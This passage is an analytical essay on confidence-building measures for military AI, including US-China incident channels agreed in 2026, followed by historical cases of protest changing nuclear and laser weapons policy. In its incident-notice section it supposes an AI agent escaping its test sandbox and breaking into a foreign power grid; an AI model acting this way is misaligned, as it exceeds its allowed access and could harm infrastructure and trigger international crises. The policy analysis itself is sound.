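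Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies had become less common since the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Relations between the countries were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only cause. Its hardest test came in October 1973, when both countries had large fleets close together in the Mediterranean and neither fired on the other.

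The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement made accidents between the American and Soviet navies less likely, but both could still build as many ships as they liked and sail them almost anywhere. The agreement also could not settle whether American warships had a right to be where they were in the Black Sea in February 1988, when two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two of them over that dispute.

### A call that China refused

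On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US government said the balloon was for spying, while China said it was for studying the weather. Within hours, US defense secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line the two countries had agreed to set up in 2008. China refused the call, and its defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

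Hotlines between the United States and China have failed for political rather than technical reasons. American officials tend to see a hotline as most useful when relations are at their worst, while China has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure. Chinese leaders may also worry that a dependable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. Even the 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement required each government to deliver messages to its leader but did not oblige the leader to answer. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way if Beijing stopped replying in protest at new chip controls.

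### Measures proposed for AI

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, applies these precedents to military AI. One of its main proposals is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement, with rules for how drones and other uncrewed vehicles behave near foreign forces. States could also mark autonomous vehicles and keep them out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre also want governments to be more open about how they test military AI, to keep nuclear launch decisions under strict human control and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

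The rules on behaviour look the most practical of these. A foreign captain can see and film a drone boat that comes too close, whether a person or software is steering it. A promise about testing is hard to verify, like any safety assurance, because outsiders can't see how carefully a military tested the boat's software.

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), points out that the UN talks on conventional weapons cover only things that are recognisably weapons. They leave out a language model that a ministry uses to summarise intelligence, even though a mistake in the summary could also start a crisis. The table lists the workshop's proposals and a difficulty each would face today.

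| Measure | How it could work | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Officials contact each other directly in an emergency | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Governments or developers report failures so that others can look for the same fault | Reports may bring lawsuits or show attackers a weakness |
| Model and system cards | A developer publishes what a model can do and how it tested the model | Armies are unlikely to publish them for weapons |
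| Content provenance and watermarks | Labels show where a recording came from, so that officials can spot a forged speech or order sooner | A forger can use a model that adds no label |
| Collaborative red teaming | Experts from several countries try to make a model misbehave | They also learn how to attack it |
| Table-top exercises | Officials act out an imaginary crisis together | They may hide what they would really do |
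| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Developers use the same tests and compare results | Developers can train models to pass a known test |

Shoker and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures take less effort to negotiate than treaties because fewer parties need to agree on them. Governments can also start with modest measures and add to them as the technology changes. However, the paper acknowledges that measures that are easy to modify are also easy to abandon. Several of the paper's authors worked for AI companies, which have an interest in voluntary measures, though governments could adopt most of the proposed measures themselves.

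They also observe that states dislike revealing their abilities and are even less willing to limit them without a guarantee that their rivals will do the same. They answer that safety research is separate from performance research, so a company can share the first and keep the second private. This separation holds for a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It holds less well for cyber tests, because a result that shows a model is dangerous usually also shows that it is capable.

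Puscas drew up a list of possible confidence-building measures for AI, discussed them with states at a closed workshop, and surveyed a group of UN members on how acceptable each measure was and how much effect it would have. Both questions matter because governments may readily accept a measure that changes nothing. Puscas describes the responses as preliminary. She also found that, although many governments had called for such measures, there had been hardly any discussion in multilateral talks of what the measures would contain or who would take part.

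China's contacts with Europe suggest some interest in multilateral rules. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting stronger international governance of military AI and a role for the UN. The Egyptian news site El-Balad, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they also agreed to keep talking about export controls. Beijing has commercial reasons to seek good relations with the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips. The statement contains little about Chinese weapons, but China may find it easier to discuss military AI with the Dutch than with the United States, its most likely opponent in a war.

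### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest commitment the two countries have made about military AI.

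The agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was also easy to reach, since neither government had shown any desire to let a computer launch the weapons. It did not cover AI systems that advise the person who decides. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI used outside nuclear forces can also make nuclear war more likely, for example by leaving leaders less time to think.

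#### The September agreement

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts from the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly identical. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and expects the next exchange "by" November, where the State Council's has "in" November.

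The difference in names matters because governments need to know which systems an incident channel covers. If American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, they may not report an accident involving a simple targeting program. Puscas recounts that European and North American states feared different definitions would cause similar misunderstandings in cyber security, so their first set of cyber confidence-building measures, agreed in 2013, included an exchange of national terminology.

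Economic officials run the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held a first conversation about AI during their trade consultations, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

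Both men are senior and meet regularly, which should help if they need to reach their presidents quickly. But neither commands troops, so a warning about a stray drone would still have to reach officers who do. The arrangement also mixes safety with trade disputes, because Beijing has to discuss AI accidents with Bessent's department, which is helping to restrict China's AI industry. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says that the department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips.

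#### Whether the November dialogue met

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to discuss how to keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention these subjects. The Chinese foreign ministry had said in late September only that it was ready to continue the dialogue and that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua.

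On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as planned for that month. UDN, the only outlet known to have given a date, reported that the two governments had settled on 27 November. There is no confirmation yet that the meeting took place.

#### The Shenzhen understanding

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

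The first would affect every drone that chooses its own target. An army could satisfy the second by having a general approve an offensive in which machines choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the US government has not explained how much human involvement is enough.

VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that no written statement after the meeting included the understanding. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. The table compares the two governments' accounts.

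| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Humans should control the decision | The same |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Subjects of the next exchange | Testing before release and human command | No specific subjects |
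| Conventional military operations (November 2026) | A human must take part, at least in major ones | AI in general should stay under human control |

Beijing may have agreed to more in private than it has said in public, but other governments would be mistaken to treat Bessent's version as a Chinese commitment. If China later fielded a weapon that broke his rule, it could truthfully say that it had never published such a promise. Critics can hold the United States to Bessent's words more easily because he is in its cabinet.

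Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The officers who approved Lavender's targets were formally in control, but they spent about 20 seconds on each one. Liao noted that the Chinese army wants AI partly so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

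### An incident notice, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its isolated environment and breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Nobody ordered this, but Chinese officials could mistake it for American intelligence preparing to cut off the power. The incident channel exists to prevent such mistakes. The table follows a warning from discovery to reply and marks what the governments have not publicly defined.

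| Step | What exists | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The electricity company can see the intrusion, and the developer has records of what its agent did | Who has to connect the two, and how long the developer must keep its records |
| Domestic reporting | China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cyber incidents. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report certain safety incidents to a state office | Which federal office an American developer must tell, and how quickly |
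| Threshold | A reference to "serious" incidents by Bessent | What counts as serious, and whether near misses and military systems qualify |
| Message | An agreement to have a channel | Who sends the message, what it must contain and how soon |
| Reply | No published rule | Whether the other side must answer, share its own records or delay retaliation while it investigates |

Slow domestic reporting is the gap most likely to cause trouble. Chinese officials could learn about the intrusion within an hour of its discovery, while the American government might not hear about it for weeks. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach until twelve weeks after it happened. If Beijing used the channel to ask whether the United States was responsible, an American official might deny it in good faith. When the truth came out, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next denial.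 The channel therefore cannot work properly until the United States has a fast way to learn about accidents from its own companies.

The threshold for notifying other governments of an AI incident is hard to set because such incidents vary so much. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war, and both governments knew what a detonation was. In 1975, 35 countries agreed in Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres. They set the threshold at 25,000 troops, which avoided arguments about what counted as "large".

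A rule for reporting AI incidents could be based on the type of system affected. A government might have to report any AI agent from its territory that entered another country's power grid, hospitals or military networks, even if it did no damage. A broader rule covering every unauthorised visit to a foreign website could produce more trivial reports than officials could handle. A rule limited to incidents that caused deaths or major damage would exclude the cases in which a warning could still help.

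Governments could base AI incident notices on a Cold War model. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices in agreed formats through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night. A notice about an AI agent's intrusion could give the time, the internet addresses involved, whether the agent was still running and what the developer had done to stop it. These details would not reveal how the company built the model.

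If a government notified China that an AI agent had accidentally broken into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might suspect that the accident was a cover story for spying. Including the addresses the intruder had used would make the notice more credible. A spy with secret access to the grid would lose it by revealing them, so a dishonest government has more to lose by sending them than an honest one. The electricity company could check the addresses against its own records. They would not prove that the break-in was accidental, but the company's engineers could use them to shut the agent out.

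The AI channel could repeat the failure of 2023 if a message goes unanswered. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for reporting and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments could agree on a minimum reply, such as an acknowledgement within an hour that commits the receiver to nothing else. They could also test the line regularly, so that staff answer it routinely and refusing to answer requires a deliberate decision.

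### Whether CBMs replace restraint

Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons worry that governments will adopt confidence-building measures (CBMs) to avoid anything stronger. Puscas found that states' statements about CBMs matched their views on a treaty. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs must not replace binding rules. Russia discussed CBMs without reference to such rules, and Turkey wanted to give CBMs priority. Britain took a middle position, saying that CBMs did not rule out a treaty and that a treaty would need them in order to work in practice.

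The Cold War record gives some support to the British view. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. Washington and Moscow signed their first major limits on nuclear missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The CBMs did not prevent these limits. They may not have helped bring the limits about either, since fear after the Cuban crisis and the later improvement in relations could explain both the CBMs and the limits.

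Confidence-building measures can become stronger over time. The notices of military exercises agreed in Helsinki in 1975 were voluntary, but a 1986 agreement in Stockholm added verification, and by 1990 European governments were exchanging military information every year. This took 15 years and required a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a similar pace would leave many generations of models without firm rules.

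The best argument that confidence-building measures restrain states is that they give officials somewhere to present evidence. At the annual naval meetings, American and Soviet officers could complain about what a particular captain did on a particular day without a public quarrel. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a channel created for nuclear notices to warn Russia against interfering further in the US presidential election. American officials saw no increase in cyberattacks on election day, though nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the warning was the reason.

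An AI channel could do something similar. A private notice would carry less risk of backlash than a public accusation. If officials on both sides examined the same accident, each might become more confident that the other took the danger seriously, which could slightly reduce r, the expected chance that the rival deploys first. The channel would do little to raise K, the political cost of deploying, because voters and other countries would probably never see the notices.

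Secrecy could also let two governments hide an embarrassing failure that their citizens ought to know about. To address this, the governments could publish a short account of each incident after a fixed period, as security researchers do with software flaws.

A CBM replaces a binding limit only if the government would otherwise have accepted one. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails when he agreed to the alert system in September. It is therefore hard to see which limit the system displaced. The objection that CBMs replace limits is more convincing for autonomous weapons, where the United States offered talks on voluntary guidelines to countries that wanted binding rules.

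## Weapons decisions that pressure delayed or changed

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which followed the hotline agreement in 1963, ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the open air after nine years of public alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion scatters. The three governments kept testing bombs underground, so any victory for the protesters was partial.

A government under pressure over a weapon can give way in four ways. It can *delay* its plans without changing them, *relocate* the activity to a place where it bothers fewer people, *modify* the weapon or the limits on its use, or *abandon* the weapon. Campaigners tend to ask for abandonment but get one of the other three.

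Four of the five cases below involve nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, including that AI has many more uses and is harder to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison can still show what would not work for AI.

### Atmospheric testing, 1954–63

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced fifteen, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The fallout made people severely ill on Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, and left some islands uninhabitable for years, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew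 reached home two weeks later with burned skin and bleeding gums, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*).

The United States controlled access to the islanders but not to the boat. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, which was untrue. Japanese scientists made their own measurements. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the health department in Osaka called in a biophysicist, Yasushi Nishiwaki, about the boat's tuna. Nishiwaki later passed data on the ash to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, who worked out that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. This finding revealed part of the bomb's design and showed that it was much dirtier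 than American officials had let the public believe.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks of the explosion, and by the end of 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. President Dwight Eisenhower's officials considered a moratorium in the spring of 1954 and rejected it, but reconsidered it four years later. By then the American chemist Linus Pauling had given the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists, and a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), was campaigning for a halt.

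On 27 March 1958 an Ad Hoc Working Group (1958) sent Eisenhower's science adviser a report on whether a halt to nuclear testing was technically feasible. Its appendices covered how to hide underground tests, planned American warheads, and the effect of a moratorium on Soviet weapons. In the decision rule's terms, the group was estimating G, the benefit lost by waiting, and how far a rival could exploit the wait. Four days later the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing after two last Soviet explosions in early November.

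The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can move American arms control policy through elections, through Congress, or by giving arguments to officials who already want talks. The third best fits 1958. Eisenhower had brought more scientists into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and they disputed the Atomic Energy Commission's claim that nobody could monitor a test ban. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried about losing foreign opinion to Moscow.

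#### The moratorium collapses

The halt was an informal promise without inspectors, and it lasted about 34 months. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Eisenhower and then John F. Kennedy came under pressure at home to resume testing (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Khrushchev resumed first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Leaders of non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade that same day, and he evidently decided he could tolerate their disapproval. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the two countries carried out more than 170 tests.

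#### What the baby teeth proved

In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body stores like calcium. The government had been studying the same danger for years. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, recount that the Atomic Energy Commission had asked how many weapons could explode before the fallout endangered humanity. The St Louis survey was public, and parents eventually sent in about 320,000 of their children's teeth (Munz (2021), in *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth*).

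The survey's influence on the treaty is easy to exaggerate. Before signing, Kennedy could have seen the preliminary result, which appeared in *Science* in November 1961 and showed strontium-90 levels in children's teeth rising through the 1950s. WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey*, an online encyclopedia entry, says that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that the findings helped persuade him to sign. But children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969, so he could not have seen that figure when he signed.

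Eric Reiss, a St Louis physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Negotiators had already agreed the treaty by then, so his testimony could help with ratification but not with the decision to negotiate. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* says that Kennedy cited the findings. His televised speech of July 1963, quoted in PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, mentioned "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" but not teeth. The PeaceVoice article also says that the survey's organisers sent results to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It says Kennedy was already seeking a treaty, so the survey probably strengthened his existing view.

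#### Why the tests went underground

Negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they failed because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Other countries can detect atmospheric tests from a distance, without inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water.

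The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty can be explained well without the protesters. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Their governments had just finished enormous series of nuclear tests and wanted to make it harder for other countries to build bombs. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to ask Khrushchev about ways of limiting China's nuclear programme. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista adds in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Western scientists had helped persuade Soviet officials through years of private meetings.

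Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, gives protest much more credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). Wiesner later gave more credit to Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace than to the government's own arms controllers, though he had wanted a treaty all along and had reason to be generous to his allies. The best evidence for Wittner's view is that fallout had made testing a political issue in so many countries. Without that pressure, the two governments would have had less reason to settle for a treaty that left their weapons programmes almost intact. Pressure deserves a large share of the credit for moving tests underground, but it produced very little arms control.

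The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty made it easier to develop new weapons because underground tests became routine. Well over a thousand followed, and some leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). However, Burr and Montford suggest that the treaty was a major success for public health, and PeaceVoice reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in four years.

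The treaty also ended the harm that people had been protesting. Wittner (2003) writes in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* that the disarmament movement was dormant by the early 1970s. It revived in the mid-1970s, just before a newspaper report gave it something new to oppose.

### The neutron bomb, 1977–81

On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* reporter Walter Pincus revealed that the US energy research budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". This was a small hydrogen bomb that produced less blast and more radiation than an ordinary one. The army wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery shells in Europe, where it could kill the crews of Soviet tanks while doing less damage to nearby German towns.

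The public evidence was a line in a budget, not a leaked test failure or an accident. American officials had already described the weapon to their NATO allies in 1976 and heard no objection. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) shows from Dutch, German and American archives how Pincus's description fixed the public's view of the weapon as a bomb that killed people and spared buildings. Its defenders never overcame that view. One American official, in an oral history collected by ADST, an association of US diplomats, defied anyone to turn the weapon's effects into "any kind of public virtue".

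Critics also made the serious argument that generals might be readier to use a nuclear weapon that did less damage to its surroundings, and that a small nuclear war could become a large one. Supporters replied that a weapon NATO could credibly use would deter an invasion. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald's account of the growing stigma against nuclear weapons, helps explain why the critics did better. People who thought any nuclear use was illegitimate considered a more usable bomb worse than a more destructive one.

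In July Egon Bahr, a prominent West German Social Democrat, called the weapon "a symbol of the perversion of thought". That month national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Jimmy Carter that NATO officials wanted the weapon but were "terrified by the political consequences", Gizmodo reports. Opposition was strongest in the Netherlands, where 1.2 million people signed a petition. The Dutch defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned over the issue in March 1978, and parliament passed a non-binding resolution against production. On 19 March, 50,000 people marched in Amsterdam.

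#### How much was Moscow's work

The Soviet Union campaigned hard against the weapon. A declassified CIA study from 1977 found that the earliest sustained propaganda came from Moscow. It also found that Soviet front groups then organised demonstrations in many countries, where they mixed with genuine protesters (InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*). Communists led the Dutch campaign, and the Soviet ambassador in The Hague later received an award for his part in it.

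Moscow's moral objections were insincere. According to a 1981 news report, *Soviets 'have tested neutron weapon'*, Leonid Brezhnev had told visiting American senators in 1978 that his country had tested a neutron warhead before dropping the project. But Soviet propaganda does not explain why a Christian Democratic minister resigned. Van Dijk judges that the Soviet campaign mattered much less than the willingness of so many Westerners to listen to critics of the arms race.

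#### Carter's deferral

By March 1978 American and West German officials had worked out a compromise on the neutron bomb. The United States would announce production but offer not to deploy the weapon if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missile. If Moscow refused, the allies would accept deployment. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, insisted that at least one other country also take the weapon, but none had agreed. On 4 April President Carter asked the German foreign minister whether Germany would deploy it alone, and got no promise. Three days later Carter announced that he was deferring production.

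Van Dijk thinks no single ally determined Carter's decision. Carter had never wanted to take responsibility alone, and he did not get the political support he was waiting for. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, argues instead that Carter doubted the weapon's military value because he feared that using it would lead to all-out nuclear war. In Viola's view, neither European resistance nor moral scruples explain the decision.

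Viola's own documents make this hard to accept entirely. In August 1978, four months after the deferral, Carter told Brzezinski that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it. Viola also says Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages, and most of those disadvantages came from the protests. Carter's doubts made him easier to persuade, but without the uproar he would probably have approved a routine replacement for existing warheads.

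The deferral brought Carter more criticism than anything else he had done in foreign affairs, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*. The campaign against the neutron bomb also helped to bring about a larger deployment. NATO governments wanted to show that they could still make a difficult decision, and in December 1979 they agreed to deploy 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe.

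#### Reagan's order

Carter's deferral was also less complete than it looked. Viola found that the United States began making the warhead's components in 1978 and held off only on assembling them. Ronald Reagan wrote the same in his diary on 31 July 1981, adding, "We're just putting them together" (Reagan (1981), in *Diary Entry 07/31/1981*).

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 7* (1981), dated 6 August, authorised production of a weapon but restricted its storage to the United States and allowed no deployment. Censors blacked out the weapon's name in the released copy. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thinks the missing words are almost certainly "enhanced radiation", the technical name for the neutron bomb, and notes that two such warheads went into production that August and September (FAS (2012)).

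Reagan also wrote in his diary that his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, was worried about how Europe would react. The restriction on deployment therefore looks like a lasting effect of the earlier protests, which delayed assembly by about three years and helped keep the weapon out of Europe permanently. George H. W. Bush withdrew America's ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from service after 1991, when the Soviet tanks they were meant to stop were already leaving Germany.

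### French tests in the Pacific

France refused to join the 1963 treaty. It had been testing in the Algerian desert, and after Algeria became independent it moved the programme to Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia, where it exploded more than 40 devices in the atmosphere between 1966 and 1974.

Monitoring stations in Australia and New Zealand detected the fallout. The doses were small, and France said they were harmless. The two governments answered that France had no right to drop any radioactive material on them without their consent, so they did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill. They sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973.

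In June the court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the case was pending. France said the court had no jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and tested again in July. Australian unions refused to handle French ships and mail. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board.

The change came a year later under a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. In June 1974 his office announced that France would be ready to move its testing underground after that summer's tests, and he and his ministers repeated this publicly. In December the court decided by nine votes to six that it no longer had a dispute to settle, because these statements legally bound France to stop atmospheric testing. Courts rarely treat a government's promises abroad as legally binding, and France had signed no agreement.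 France held its first underground test in the Pacific in June 1975.

France would probably have moved its nuclear tests underground eventually. It had already carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria, so it knew how, and it was preparing shafts in the Pacific. The lawsuit and the boycotts may have brought the move forward, and they made it harder to reverse. France has not tested in the atmosphere since.

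#### The last series

François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear testing in April 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced on 13 June 1995 that France would hold up to eight more tests by the following May and then sign a complete ban. The first took place on 5 September. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal the next day. Shoppers in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and northern Europe boycotted French wine. In December the UN General Assembly voted 85 to 18 to deplore nuclear testing.

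New Zealand tried to reopen its old case against France in the International Court of Justice. The judges refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. New Zealand therefore could not use its earlier success to challenge the tests that France had moved underground.

Chirac ended the series in January 1996 after six tests. He said France had the data it needed, which may well have been true, since the main purpose was to check a new warhead and gather information for computer simulations. Protest plausibly helped persuade France to cancel two tests and finish four months early, but it didn't bring about the end of French testing, which Chirac had promised before the boycotts began.

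France made a less noticed but possibly more important decision on 10 August 1995. As protests grew, it said that it would support a test ban with no exemption for very small explosions, which French officials had previously wanted. The announcement looks like an attempt to calm critics, and it made the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 stronger than it might otherwise have been. France ratified the treaty in 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site.

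### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A powerful enough laser can also destroy the retina of a soldier who looks towards it, and by the early 1990s several countries were developing portable models for use against eyes or optical sights. Sweden and Switzerland had suggested a ban in 1986 but found little support.

The Red Cross began with medical evidence. Between 1989 and 1991 it brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists, laser specialists and military lawyers, and it published their findings in *Blinding Weapons* (1993). Surgeons can repair many battlefield wounds, but they could not treat a burned retina. The Red Cross argued that blinding someone for life went beyond what an army needed to put a soldier out of action.

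In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report showing that the danger was close. It described American laser programmes, including a rifle-mounted device called the Laser Countermeasure System. The US Army said the device was for use against sights and sensors. Meanwhile, a Chinese state company had been advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and its brochure listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the uses.

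The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but in early September 1995 it announced that it would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty. On 13 October, in Vienna, governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which talks on autonomous weapons were later held. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser system that autumn.

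#### What armies gave up

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, because they had other ways of stopping a soldier and few had bought the lasers or trained anyone to use them. They also had selfish reasons to agree, since a guerrilla group with a cheap laser could blind American pilots, and blinded veterans would need care for the rest of their lives. F was low in the decision rule because an army without blinding lasers could still defeat one that had them.

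The protocol's narrow wording also limited what states had to give up. It bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It allows range-finders, lasers that dazzle temporarily and lasers aimed at equipment, even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident. The Laser Countermeasure System might have been legal under these terms, so the US Army may have given up more than the protocol required when it cancelled the system.

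Pressure was probably the main reason states abandoned blinding lasers, though the weapon might have failed anyway. The Swedish proposal had made little progress for nine years, but the Pentagon reversed its policy within four months of the Human Rights Watch report. Of the five cases, this is the clearest abandonment of a type of weapon. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, but there is no public record of any army using blinding lasers on a large scale.

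### Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, 1989–91

The Soviet Union exploded 456 nuclear devices near the city of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989. Officials knew that fallout from the early tests had made villagers ill, and they studied the victims at a clinic disguised as a centre for brucellosis, a disease of livestock. For forty years nobody could protest, and few people outside the region knew about the harm.

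By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and called the first competitive national elections. On 12 February an underground test leaked radioactive gas. Bowdoin College's *Nevada Semipalatinsk* (2023) identifies the leak as the event that set off the opposition. Two weeks later Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known poet running for the new parliament, was due to read his verse on television but talked about the tests instead. Two days after that, 5,000 people met at the Writers' Union building in Alma-Ata, then the Kazakh capital, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*.

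They called their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. Delegations visited American cities and the Western Shoshone people, who claim the land where the Nevada site stands (History Workshop). The name also helped at home, because activists who wanted both superpowers to stop testing were harder to dismiss as enemies of the Soviet Union. Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) describes a rally where families followed a Kazakh tradition by throwing stones onto a pile to symbolically bury the tests, while Suleimenov called on both presidents to sign a ban.

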